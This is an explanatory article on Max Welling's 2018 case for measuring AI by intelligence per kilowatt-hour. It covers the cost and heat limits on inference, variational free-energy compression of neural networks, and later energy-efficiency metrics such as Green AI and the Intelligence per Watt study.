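# Max Welling's "intelligence per kilowatt-hour" argument on the energy cost of AI

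## What did Welling argue, and on what grounds?

In a series of talks in 2018, the Dutch computer scientist Max Welling proposed measuring AI systems by their intelligence per kilowatt-hour, meaning their useful performance divided by the energy they use to deliver it. At the time, researchers mostly compared systems by accuracy alone, such as how many images a program labels correctly. Welling argued that this would soon change because energy would limit what AI could do and where it could run.

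Welling trained as a physicist, completing a doctorate on quantum gravity in 1998 under Gerard 't Hooft, who later won a Nobel Prize. He then held research posts at Caltech, University College London and the University of Toronto. The conference book of the International Conference on Machine Learning, ICML (2018), lists him as research chair in machine learning at the University of Amsterdam and a vice president at Qualcomm, an American designer of mobile phone chips. He had joined Qualcomm in summer 2017, when it bought Scyfer, a deep-learning company he had co-founded as a spin-off of the university.

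### Terms and units

A neural network computes its output from its input through layers of simple arithmetic units. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. Training adjusts these numbers using examples. Inference means running the trained network to get an answer, which happens every time someone uses the service. It can take place in a data center (the "cloud") or on an edge device, such as a phone, a hearing aid or a car, which runs the network itself and sends no data away. Welling's argument is mostly about inference, since it concerns the cost of running a service and the limits of small devices.

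Welling used the kilowatt-hour in the title of his talks and the joule in his blog post, while Qualcomm's slides used the watt-hour. All three are units of energy and differ only in scale, so systems would rank the same in any of them. A watt-hour is 3,600 joules, and a kilowatt-hour, the unit on household electricity bills, is 3.6 million joules, which is what a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour.

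### The talks and texts of 2018

Welling made the argument before the keynote that made it known. Welling (2018), *Intelligence per Kilowatthour*, an abstract for a colloquium at the Amsterdam physics institute AMOLF on 7 May, contains the whole economic case in the same words that the conference book printed two months later. In an interview later that May, Qualcomm's *Dr. Max Welling on how AI will impact the world*, he predicted that deep learning would "fairly soon" use too much energy and "hit a ceiling", in data centers as well as on phones.

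Welling then gave the keynote in Stockholm on the morning of 12 July, as one of four invited talks at a conference that had received a record 2,473 paper submissions. No transcript seems to exist, so the written record of the talk consists of the abstract and the notes that listeners put online.

Welling also gave a lecture with nearly the same title, which the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, put on YouTube. The video appears to date from about 2018, because an entry on a video-sharing site, *artificial intelligence per kilowatt-hour*, gave its age as six years in a copy from November 2024. A listener's blog post on the keynote, *[ICML 2018] Day 3* (2018), mentions that a video of another Welling talk on the subject was already online on 12 July. If that was the Turing lecture, it came before the Stockholm keynote. The chapter list in Class Central's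 *Artificial Intelligence per Kilowatt-Hour* starts with medical uses of deep learning, moves on to "AI is not for free" and the "explosive growth" of networks, and ends with ways of shrinking them.

Welling's reasons appear in most detail in two Qualcomm documents, the July 2018 slide deck *Accelerating algorithmic and hardware advancements for power efficient on-device AI* and a blog post he signed on 13 August, *How algorithmic advances make power-efficient AI possible*. The post carries a notice that the opinions are the author's own, but Qualcomm sells phone processors, and the argument that AI must use little enough energy to run on a phone suits that business. This commercial interest is a reason to check the premises, most of which can be checked.

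### The argument

Put in order, the case runs like this:

1. Neural networks are growing exponentially, and their energy use with them, while their accuracy improves only a little.
2. A service must create more value than it costs to run.
3. Batteries and heat limit how much power a small device can use.
4. The brain is about 100 times more energy-efficient than current hardware, so large improvements are possible.
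5. Therefore people will come to judge AI algorithms by the intelligence they provide per unit of energy.

Welling's evidence for growth was a chart of network sizes, which appears in both the slides and the blog post. The table lists the chart's points. The last column, calculated from those points, shows the doubling time implied by each row and the next.

| Year | Network on the chart | Parameters (approx.) | Implied doubling time since previous row |
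|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | First neural network | 10 | – |
| 1988 | NetTalk | 20,000 | 4.1 years |
| 2009 | Geoffrey Hinton's deep belief net | 10 million | 2.3 years |
| 2013 | Google and Yahoo | 1 billion | 7 months |
| 2017 | "Extremely large" networks | 137 billion | 7 months |
| 2025 | Projection | 100 trillion | 10 months |

The projection of 100 trillion parameters by 2025 was bold, since that is roughly the number of synapses in a human brain. But it was far below the 2.6 quadrillion or so that networks would have reached by then if they had kept growing at their 2013 to 2017 pace.

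The chart is weaker evidence about energy. Its vertical axis is labeled "energy consumption", but the figures beside the points are parameter counts, which are only a rough proxy for energy use. Fetching a parameter from memory and multiplying by it both take energy, but some networks use each parameter many times per answer, and others use only a fraction of their parameters for any one input. The chart also has no scale for accuracy, and Welling's blog post gives no accuracy figures to support its claim of "small, yet significant, improvements in accuracy for exponential increases in energy consumption". The Qualcomm deck adds figures on computing in general, including a forecast that data centers could use 20% of the world's electricity by 2025 and an estimate that bitcoin mining used as much energy in 2017 as Ireland did, but none of them isolates AI.

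Growth in network size raises energy use only if it outpaces improvements in chips. Welling acknowledged this in the May interview with Qualcomm, saying that AI could not improve unless Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, kept pace. On the chart, networks grow about 730-fold between 2017 and 2025, while chips would improve 16-fold if the work they do per joule doubled every two years. Assuming that energy per answer rises in proportion to parameters, each answer would then take about 46 times as much energy in 2025 as in 2017. These assumptions are crude, but they show why Welling expected a ceiling even as hardware steadily improved.

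### What a micro-dollar buys

Any business must earn more from a service than the service costs, but the premise has force here because that cost may have to be very low. According to the slides, a viable service "may require cost as low as a micro-dollar" per transaction, which is a millionth of a dollar. The examples are personalized advertisements and recommendations, security monitoring by image and sound, and efficiency improvements in cities and factories.

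The energy this allows is easy to work out. Assume that electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour and that the operator pays for nothing else. Then

$$\frac{\$0.000001}{\$0.10 \text{ per kWh}} = 0.00001 \text{ kWh} = 36 \text{ joules}.$$

A processor that draws 300 watts uses 36 joules in about an eighth of a second. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, a micro-dollar buys only 18 joules. The energy allowance also shrinks if the micro-dollar has to cover chips, buildings and staff. If electricity made up a fifth of the total cost, a micro-dollar would cover about 7 joules at the original price.

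The slides do not derive the micro-dollar limit, which plainly applies to services that give very many answers worth very little each. A service that could spend one cent on electricity per answer would have 360,000 joules to work with, ten thousand times as much. The limit therefore matters a great deal for advertising and hardly at all for reading skin and eye images, which was among the medical examples in the Turing lecture. The premise also does not fully support the conclusion, because a company that watches its costs cares about intelligence per dollar. Intelligence per kilowatt-hour is a good substitute only where energy makes up much of the total cost, or where the other costs rise and fall with it.

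### Batteries, heat and the brain

Small devices face physical limits that revenue cannot lift. A phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours, or 54,000 joules. At 36 joules per answer, that is enough for 1,500 answers, with nothing left for the screen or the radio. Nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, which a thin phone without a fan sheds slowly. In the ICML abstract, Welling warned that the heat from edge devices could become "too high to be safe". The slides describe the difficulty of running computation-heavy, real-time, always-on workloads in a light device whose battery has to last all day. His example in the keynote was a smart hearing aid.

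This premise holds only for AI that has to run on the device, because a phone can also send its data to a data center and wait for the answer. Welling did not expect everything to move to the edge. When asked in the Qualcomm interview, he guessed at a hybrid of edge and cloud. According to the abstract, either companies will find energy-hungry AI too expensive to run, or edge devices will get too hot. These two limits apply to different cases, so one may still constrain AI if the other does not.

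Cost and heat are Welling's reasons for wanting efficient AI, and the brain is his reason for thinking it attainable. He wrote that evolution has been under pressure to limit the energy used by intelligence for millions of years, and has produced brains about 100 times more energy-efficient than modern hardware. He also cited the sea squirt, which eats its own brain once it no longer needs it. The brain would show that such efficiency is physically possible even if the factor were 50 or 1,000, but whether engineers can achieve it with digital chips remains open. The slides credit the factor of 100 to Welling, but neither they nor the blog post explain how he arrived at it or which tasks he compared.

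### A forecast and a recommendation

Welling's conclusion can refer to two different claims. One is the forecast, in the Qualcomm slides, that AI algorithms "will be measured" before long by how much intelligence they deliver per watt-hour. *Our favourite papers ICML 2018* (RBC Borealis, 2018), an attendee's report for the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research arm, quotes almost the same sentence from a keynote slide, but with kilowatt-hours. In the blog post, Welling wrote that he believed the benchmark for AI "will soon change".

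The other claim is a recommendation. David Abel, then a researcher at Brown University, took detailed notes on the keynote, published as *ICML 2018 Notes* (Abel, 2018). He gives its main claim as "we should think about" the intelligence that an algorithm yields per kilowatt-hour. "Should" may be Abel's paraphrase, since the slide had "will". It is a natural paraphrase, though, because Welling was speaking to people who design algorithms, and he spent much of the hour on how to make them run more efficiently, with a method for shrinking networks that he derived from the physics of free energy.

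The recommendation could be right even if the forecast is wrong. The forecast fails if buyers and researchers go on comparing AI systems by ability and price, however sound the reasons behind it, but a measure may be worth using even when few people use it. The recommendation also needs less support. It holds if energy costs something and researchers who track it build better systems, while the forecast requires energy to become so tight a limit that people soon change how they compare systems.

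Welling's wording is much more cautious in the abstract than on the slide. In the abstract, he calls energy only "one of the determining factors" to come and writes that the next battleground "might well be" a race for the most efficient combination of hardware and algorithms. Energy could weigh heavily in engineering decisions without intelligence per kilowatt-hour becoming the standard measure of AI. Using that measure would also require a number for intelligence, which Welling does not define as a quantity in the abstract, the slides or the blog post. The only experiment in the Qualcomm post comes closest, comparing an image classifier's accuracy with how far the network had been compressed, but it does not report energy use.

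## How does the physics of free energy lead to smaller networks?

Near the start of the keynote, Welling restated its title as an equation from physics:

$$\text{Free energy} = \text{Energy} - \text{Entropy}$$

Free energy is a physical system's energy minus its temperature times its entropy, which measures how widely the system spreads over its possible states. With the temperature set to 1, the same expression appears in Bayesian statistics, where minimizing it fits a network to data while leaving each weight as uncertain as the data allow. Weights that stay uncertain need few bits or none, so the calculation also shows how to shrink the network.

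### The free-energy bound

Let X be the training data and Θ the network's weights. The prior, P(Θ), is the probability of each setting of the weights before the data arrive. The likelihood, P(X|Θ), is the probability of the data under a network with weights Θ. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, P(Θ|X) = P(X|Θ)P(Θ)/P(X).

The difficulty is P(X), which is an average over every possible setting of all the weights. No computer can work this out for a large network. Variational methods therefore choose a simpler distribution Q(Θ), such as a separate bell curve for each weight, and adjust it to raise a lower bound on log P(X):

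$$\log P(X) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\log P(X|\Theta)] - \mathrm{KL}[Q(\Theta)\,\|\,P(\Theta)]$$

Here E_Q is the average over weights sampled from Q. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log Q(Θ)/P(Θ) under Q. It measures how far Q is from the prior and is zero only when the two are the same. The two sides of the inequality differ by the divergence between Q and the true posterior, so raising the bound brings Q closer to the posterior.

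Reversing the sign of the bound and writing out the divergence gives the variational free energy:

$$F = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[-\log P(X|\Theta) - \log P(\Theta)]}_{\text{energy}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[-\log Q(\Theta)]}_{\text{entropy}}$$

The energy is low for weights that fit the data and have a high prior probability. The entropy is high when Q covers a wide range of weights. Minimizing the energy alone would give a single best setting of the weights, each with unlimited precision, but subtracting the entropy favors a spread of settings. In physics, the Boltzmann distribution has the lowest free energy, and it gives each state a probability proportional to e raised to minus its energy. For the energy defined here, the Boltzmann distribution is exactly the Bayesian posterior.

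### Counting the bits in a weight

Welling took the link to compression from a 1993 paper he cited in the keynote, Hinton and van Camp's *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They imagined a sender who has both the inputs and the correct answers, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender trains a network, then transmits its weights and the corrections that turn its outputs into the correct answers. The best network makes the whole message shortest. More detailed weights shorten the corrections but take longer to describe. Hinton and van Camp wanted to stop networks from memorizing their training data, and did not argue that their method would save energy.

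The KL term in the bound is the length of the part of the message that describes the weights. Suppose the prior spreads a weight evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, a width of 1, and that after training Q spreads it evenly over some narrower range. The cost of the weight is then the logarithm of the ratio of the two widths:

$$\log_2\frac{1}{0.001} \approx 10 \text{ bits}, \qquad \log_2\frac{1}{0.9} \approx 0.15 \text{ bits}$$

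A weight that has to lie within a range of 0.001 costs about 10 bits, while a weight that can lie anywhere in a range of 0.9 costs almost nothing. (For bell curves with the same center, the costs are about 9.2 and 0.015 bits.)

A vague weight takes few bits to describe, even though the sender has to transmit a definite value, because the choice of value can carry other information. Hinton and van Camp explained this with a "bits back" argument, which Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace to work by Wallace in 1990. Say the sender writes every weight to the nearest millionth, which takes about 19.9 bits. For the vague weight, 900,000 of the million values would do, so the sender can let 19.8 bits of an unrelated message determine which one to send. The receiver can later repeat the training, work out the same range, and recover those 19.8 bits. Describing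 the weight therefore takes only the difference, about 0.15 bits.

This allows both kinds of compression. Quantization can store the precise weight in about 10 bits instead of the usual 32. Pruning can set the vague weight to zero, because any range of width 0.9 between −0.5 and 0.5 includes zero. Qualcomm's slides illustrate the idea with one weight that is "pinned down" after training and another that is "still highly uncertain".

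### From bits to joules

Variational free energy is measured in bits or nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), not joules. Its "energy" is the logarithm of a probability, so a network with low free energy does not necessarily use little electricity.

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that reading one bit from a computer's main memory takes about 5 picojoules (5 × 10⁻¹² joules), well over a billion times Landauer's limit, and that a 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 0.15 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit weight from main memory therefore takes about 80 picojoules, some 500 times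 as much as calculating with it.

Compression can save energy because the chip moves less data and does fewer or simpler operations. Cutting a weight from 32 bits to 10 saves about 110 picojoules each time a chip fetches it from main memory, whereas Landauer's limit for the 22 missing bits is a negligible 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The saving is smaller if the chip already keeps the weight close to its arithmetic units, and it may disappear if the chip can't handle 10-bit numbers efficiently.

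Ho and colleagues estimated that conventional digital chips could also become about 200 times more efficient than Nvidia's H100, a leading data-center processor of the time, give or take a factor of roughly five. Landauer's limit alone would allow a much larger gain, but a reliable transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times that minimum energy, each operation switches many transistors, and the wires between them have to be charged too. The estimate still leaves room for the hundredfold gain that Welling inferred from the brain.

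### Removing whole neurons

The fullest test of the free-energy approach came a year before the keynote, when Louizos, Ullrich and Welling published *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* (2017). Pruning a network by deleting scattered weights often doesn't make it run faster, and the computer has to store the positions of the weights that remain. The researchers therefore removed whole neurons, or whole filters in the layers that scan an image.

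They gave all the weights belonging to a neuron a shared scale. Their priors put much of the probability near zero but still allowed some large values. They trained the network by minimizing the free energy, then removed a neuron if the uncertainty in its scale was large compared with the scale itself. They used the average uncertainty of the remaining weights in each layer to decide how many bits that layer needed.

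They tested the method on two small networks that read handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and on VGG, a larger network that sorts small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10). The table shows the results for the horseshoe, one of their two priors.

| Network | Weights left | Compression from pruning | Compression with fewer bits as well | Error before and after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 (digits) | 10.6% | 9× | 23× | 1.6% → 1.9% |
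| LeNet-5 (digits) | 0.6% | 156× | 419× | 0.9% → 1.0% |
| VGG (photographs) | 5.5% | 18× | 59× | 8.4% → 9.0% |

Replacing the weights with references to a list of 32 shared values raised LeNet-5's compression to 771 times. But the computer then has to rebuild each layer before using it, so this version is impractical for running the network.

Louizos and colleagues also measured energy, which few of the compression papers did. The pruned LeNet-5 was over 100 times smaller than the original but still used about a third as much energy on a graphics processor. They could not test the benefit of using fewer bits because no common software supported it at the time.

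### Why 99.5% in one place and 3 times in another

The attendee who reported on the keynote for RBC Borealis wrote that pruning sometimes gives "compression rates of 99.5%". *Bayesian Compression* cites the same figure as the largest share of parameters that earlier researchers had managed to prune. The number probably comes from Ullrich, Meeds and Welling (2017), *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression*, whose method pulls the weights into a few clusters, one of them at zero. In the comparison table in *Bayesian Compression*, this method left 0.5% of the weights in LeNet-5.

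Welling's blog post for Qualcomm reports a much smaller figure from the company's own experiment, in which Bayesian pruning compressed ResNet-18, an image classifier, 3 times with little loss of accuracy. Part of the contrast comes from the units, but the gap is still large after conversion. Removing 99.5% of the weights is a compression of 200 times, while a compression of 3 times means removing 67%.

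The networks probably shrank by different amounts mainly because some had more unneeded weights than others. LeNet-5 only has to tell ten digits apart, yet one of its layers connects 800 inputs to 500 units, using 400,000 weights. Pruning reduced that layer to 76 inputs and 16 units, with 1,216 weights. Welling described ResNet-18 as already optimized for size, and Qualcomm tested it on a large collection of labeled images. Pruning compressed VGG by a factor of 14 to 18, depending on the prior, which puts it between the other two.

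The ResNet-18 result is therefore the better guide to what pruning can do for a network that is already efficient. In Qualcomm's chart, Bayesian pruning kept more accuracy than two other methods, one that removes channels and one that splits layers into smaller pieces. But Qualcomm does not say whether its compression ratio measures weights, bits or operations.

### Later methods and the missing entropy

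As the dataset grows, the free-energy approach gives more weight to fitting the data and less to saving bits, because the likelihood term in the bound sums over every training example while the KL term does not. In *Relaxed Quantization for Discretized Neural Networks*, Louizos, Reisser and colleagues (2018) named this as a drawback of earlier variational methods. Several later methods from Welling's groups still penalized complexity but dropped or reversed the entropy term.

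Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, gave each neuron or filter a gate that can shut it off. In the basic form of the method, with one gate per weight, training minimizes

$$\text{average error} + \lambda \sum_j \pi_j$$

where π_j is the probability that gate j is open and λ is the charge for an open gate. They derived this from the variational free energy by assuming a fixed cost for each open gate and leaving out the term that contains the gates' entropy. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way had an error of 3.83%, against 3.89% for the same network with dropout, a standard way to prevent memorization. The savings they reported are expected numbers of arithmetic operations, not measured energy.

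In *Probabilistic Binary Neural Networks*, Peters and Welling (2018) gave hearing aids, also Welling's example in the keynote, as one reason for shrinking networks to the extreme. In their method, every weight is either +1 or −1, which takes one bit instead of 32. During training, each weight has a probability of being one or the other. Minimizing the free energy would favor keeping these probabilities uncertain, but Peters and Welling wanted a single good network, so they penalized uncertainty instead. Their binary network classified 88.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92.4% for a full-precision network. Combining 16 binary networks raised accuracy to 91.2%, but required running all 16 for every answer.

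At Qualcomm, van Baalen, Louizos and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Bits*, combined pruning and quantization in one formula. For precisions up to 8 bits, it is

$$x_q = z_2\,(x_2 + z_4\,(\epsilon_4 + z_8\,\epsilon_8))$$

Here x₂ is the number rounded to 2 bits, ε₄ and ε₈ are the corrections that bring it to 4 and 8 bits, and each z is a gate that equals 0 or 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, for example, 0.45 becomes 0.333 with 2 bits, 0.467 with 4 and 0.451 with 8. If z₂ is 0, the number has no bits, so pruning is quantization to zero bits. Van Baalen and colleagues began with a variational bound but dropped the entropy because its effect is negligible for large datasets. To keep favoring compression, they made the prior stronger in proportion to the number of examples, although a prior in the strict sense would not depend on the amount of data.

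The method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and efficiency than using the same number of bits throughout the network. According to the survey *Mixed-Precision Neural Networks* (2022), the tests included ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, a network designed for phones, so they were not limited to handwritten digits.

Other methods reduce the energy needed to run a network without using the free-energy bound. Rounded values change in sudden jumps, which gives training no slope to follow. Relaxed quantization addresses this by adding noise to each number before rounding, so that a small change in a weight smoothly changes the probability of each rounded value. In *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019) quantized networks without retraining them. They rescaled the layers so that the weights covered similar ranges, then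 corrected the systematic errors that rounding introduced. With 8-bit numbers, common image networks performed almost as well as before.

Spiking networks reduce the number of operations instead of the number of weights. In *Deep Spiking Networks* (O'Connor and Welling, 2016), a unit adds up its incoming signals and sends one on only when the total crosses a threshold. The amount of computation then depends on how many signals an input sets off, not on the size of the network. On handwritten digits, the spiking network nearly matched the accuracy of a conventional one. A related scheme by O'Connor and Welling, described in *Temporally Efficient Deep Learning with Spikes* (2017), sends only rounded changes over time, which saves computation when the input changes little from one moment to the next.

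Low precision spread beyond research on small devices. In 2023, Ho and colleagues noted a general trend toward lower-precision number formats in machine learning, and they based their efficiency limit on 4-bit arithmetic.

### Fewer weights do not mean proportionally less energy

In the LeNet-5 measurement, a network with over 100 times fewer weights used only 3 times less energy, which fits earlier findings by hardware researchers. *Designing Energy-Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks using Energy-Aware Pruning* (Yang, Chen and Sze, 2016) estimates the energy that image networks use by counting their operations and memory accesses and applying energy figures based on measurements of a low-power chip. It estimates that SqueezeNet, a compact network with about 50 times fewer weights than the older AlexNet and similar accuracy, uses 33% more energy than AlexNet.

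The energy spent on a weight depends largely on how often the network uses it. Convolutional layers slide small filters across an image and reuse the same weights at every position. In AlexNet, these layers hold 3.8% of the weights but account for 72.6% of the energy. The chip also uses energy to move intermediate images between layers, and deleting weights does not necessarily make those images smaller. A standard method that removes the smallest weights cut AlexNet to 11% of its weights, but the network still used 47% of its original energy.

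Yang and colleagues then pruned the layers that used the most energy first. This left AlexNet with 9% of its weights, only slightly fewer than the standard method leaves, but cut its energy use to 27% of the original while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. On the more compact GoogLeNet, the same approach cut energy use to 62% of the original. Quantization also saves energy in their model. Going from 16 bits to 8 would cut the energy of a multiplication to a quarter, because it grows with the square of the number of bits, and the energy of a memory access to half, because it grows in direct proportion.

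These figures are estimates for one type of chip, but they are much closer to what Welling wanted to measure than a count of weights. They also provide some of the evidence missing from his blog post on how much more accurate networks are when they use more energy. Yang and colleagues found that GoogLeNet used about twice as much energy as AlexNet and was 8 percentage points more accurate, while ResNet-50 used 3.3 times as much energy as GoogLeNet and was 3 points more accurate.

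## How was the argument received, and can intelligence per unit of energy be measured?

Very few people wrote about Welling's keynote in 2018, and most of them agreed with it. A machine-learning student who watched the recording called Welling's case that AI could not keep using ever more energy "a solid argument". The student also poked fun at the ending, in which Welling mentioned that Qualcomm was hiring.

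The attendee who wrote for RBC Borealis went further than Welling's own abstract, predicting that researchers "will be forced" to measure AI per unit of energy because many tasks at the frontier would otherwise be infeasible. But, like Welling's forecast, this prediction does not follow from scarce energy alone. The attendee also pointed out that researchers can raise the ratio of intelligence to energy either by cutting the energy a system uses for a given task or by finding better ways to measure its intelligence. For example, an image classifier might deserve extra credit for explaining its decisions or for still recognizing a stop sign covered in graffiti.

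Abel and the blog post *[ICML 2018] Day 3* summarize the talk without judging it. NAVER LABS Europe (2018), the research arm of a Korean internet company, discussed a different keynote in its conference report and did not mention Welling's. Nearly 4,000 people had registered on the conference app, so a handful of blog posts is weak evidence of what the field thought.

Later work on similar measures also makes little reference to the talk. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) has a name very close to Welling's, but none of its 90 references is to him. The researchers took their inspiration from performance per watt, an older measure of computing efficiency that doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2009. Two theoretical papers, *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026), also do not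 mention Welling in their surveys of related work. These researchers probably reached the idea independently.

Qualcomm's commercial interest in low-power chips matters more for Welling's forecast than for his premises, most of which anyone can check. Qualcomm sells efficient chips, so it gains if buyers start to compare products by efficiency, and it has a reason to say that they soon will. This interest may also explain why Qualcomm emphasized always-on mobile devices so heavily, since the case for saving energy is strongest there.

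### What a usable ratio needs

The obvious number to use for intelligence is accuracy on a fixed test, but dividing accuracy by energy gives absurd results for very weak systems. On a multiple-choice test with ten options, a program that guesses at random gets 10% right. If each guess takes a millionth of a joule, the program scores

$$\frac{0.1}{0.000001 \text{ J}} = 100{,}000 \text{ per joule}.$$

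Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured a score of about 0.00009 per joule for Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on a data-center chip. Guessing scores about a billion times higher on this measure.

The same bias affects serious systems. *The Hidden Joules* (2025), an analysis of 1,200 image classifiers, found that accuracy gains fall steeply as energy use rises. When most of the accuracy takes little energy to reach, a plain ratio of accuracy to energy tends to rank small models first, even if they fail at the tasks people most need done. The simplest remedy is to set a minimum level of performance and compare energy use only among the systems that meet it.

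Another remedy is to give hard tasks more weight. Perrier defines the intelligence of a system π as

$$I(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i P_i(\pi)$$

where P_i is its performance on task i, from 0 to 1, and w_i is the weight for that task's difficulty. Dividing power by this sum gives watts per intelligence, for which lower is better.

The choice of weights can determine which system scores higher. Suppose a small system solves 90% of easy tasks and no hard ones, using 10 joules per task, while a large system solves every easy task and 60% of hard ones, using 50 joules per task. With equal weights, the small system delivers almost three times as much intelligence per joule. The large system scores higher only if a hard task counts for about six times as much as an easy one, and physics doesn't determine the right weighting.

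The energy figure also needs a boundary, which might be the chip, the whole server, or the data center with its cooling. Takahashi and Hayashi propose measuring how many bits a system learns about its environment per joule. They prove that if someone outside the boundary supplies blank memory and the energy to prepare it, a system can record any number of bits while giving off arbitrarily little heat. Its measured efficiency then has no upper limit, because the energy used to prepare the memory isn't counted. They conclude that such ratios are useful for comparing systems on the same benchmark with the same boundary, but are not universal scores.

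If the measurement includes training energy, the ratio for a given model also depends on how much the model is used. If training takes 10 gigawatt-hours and the model then answers 10 billion questions, training adds one watt-hour, or 3,600 joules, to each answer. If the model answers a hundred times as many questions, training adds 36 joules to each.

### Green AI

A year after the keynote, Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed in *Green AI* (2019) that researchers should report efficiency alongside accuracy. They distinguished "Green AI", which produces new results without increasing computation, from "Red AI", which gets them by rapidly increasing it. They argued that less computation would lower carbon emissions and let researchers with less money take part, whereas Welling's reasons had been cost and heat.

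"Green AI" suggested the number of floating-point operations, meaning the additions and multiplications needed to produce a result, as a concrete measure of efficiency. Researchers can calculate this number without measuring electricity use, and it does not change with the hardware. But it leaves out memory access, which can take more energy than the arithmetic.

A later review with the same main title as their paper, *Green AI* (2025), says other researchers build on their definition more often than on any other. But agreement on the aim did not produce a standard measure. *Position: Tensor Networks are a Valuable Asset for Green AI* (2022) notes that most papers still reported only accuracy, and that there was no established way to report efficiency. It lists carbon emissions, kilowatt-hours, operations and parameter counts as candidates, and recommends reporting several of them along with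 the hardware used.

### The *Intelligence per Watt* study

The largest attempt so far to measure something like Welling's ratio comes from Stanford University and the company Together AI. Saad-Falcon and colleagues studied how many of the questions people send to data centers could be answered on the users' own machines instead. They tested more than 20 "local" language models, which use at most 20 billion parameters at a time, on eight types of accelerator chip.

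The roughly one million questions included 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts and 500,000 reasoning problems, and the rest came from two knowledge tests. An answer to a chat prompt counted as correct if an AI judge rated it at least as good as a much larger model's answer. The researchers ran each question ten times and read the chip's power draw every 50 milliseconds.

At least one local model answered correctly in 88.7% of cases. That figure assumes a router that always picks the best model for the question. The best single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered about 71% correctly. Researchers at the chip company Graphcore point out in *Intelligence per Watt*, their review of the study, that the comparison favors local models, because the router could choose from 20 local models but only a few cloud models.

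Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. The table shows the best local model and chip that the researchers chose for each year. The last column is the average power draw, calculated from the two columns before it.

| Year | Model and chip | Correct answers | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B on Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
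| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B on Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware, which match the rise in accuracy (71.3 / 23.2) and the fall in power (293 / 171). But power also depends on the model, so the fall is not purely a hardware gain. On the same M4 Max, the study's figures for four Qwen3 models imply a draw of about 353 watts, twice as much as with GPT-OSS-120B. The rise in accuracy also cannot continue for long, because going from 71.3% to a perfect score on these questions would multiply accuracy per watt by only 1.4.

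The researchers also ran the same models on different chips. Nvidia's B200, a data-center chip, delivered 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as Apple's M4 Max, a chip for laptops and small desktops. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported 1.5 times in an earlier web summary. SambaNova's SN40L delivered more accuracy per watt than either, though SambaNova was one of the study's supporters.

Local models can still save energy overall, mainly because they are smaller. In a simulation of 80.2 million questions, the researchers sent easy ones to small models on an M4 Max and the rest to a 235-billion-parameter model in a data center. A router with 80% accuracy cut energy use by 64% compared with sending everything to the large model.

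### Power is not energy

The study's main measure divides accuracy by watts, a rate of energy use, so it doesn't account for how long each answer takes. Suppose two systems both answer 80% of questions correctly and draw 100 watts, but one takes a second per answer and uses 100 joules, while the other takes ten seconds and uses 1,000. Both score 0.008 on intelligence per watt. Welling's ratio, which divides by kilowatt-hours, would be ten times higher for the faster system.

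Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report accuracy per joule:

$$\text{per watt} = \frac{\text{average accuracy}}{\text{average power}}, \qquad \text{per joule} = \frac{\text{average accuracy}}{\text{average (power × time)}}$$

The second ratio is easier to interpret because its inverse is the energy used per correct answer, which is about 11,500 joules for Qwen3-8B on a B200.

By this measure, efficiency improved 18-fold in 16 months. Models contributed a factor of about 3 and hardware a factor of 5.9. Hardware contributes much more than it does per watt because newer chips also finish sooner. The B200's lead over the M4 Max also grows, to between 1.6 and 2.3 times.

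The researchers write that rankings stay the same whichever of their measures one uses, but their own data include clear reversals:

| Comparison | Better per watt | Better per joule |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 doing computer-terminal tasks on one M4 Max or eight Nvidia H100s | M4 Max, by 3.7 times | H100s, by 3.0 times |
| Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B on a B200 | Qwen3-32B, by 1.2 times | Qwen3-8B, by 1.5 times |
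| Qwen3-8B on a B200, answering 1 or 64 questions at once | 1 at once, by 3.5 times | 64 at once, by 12 times |

In the first comparison, the M4 Max drew 295 watts for 22 seconds, and the H100s drew 1,151 watts for 2 seconds. In the last row, answering 64 questions together raises the B200's power from 255 to 883 watts but cuts the energy per question from 6,449 to 548 joules. Data centers group questions like this to save money, even though it lowers intelligence per watt. The per-watt figure in that row is based on the chip's total power and assumes that accuracy stays the same.

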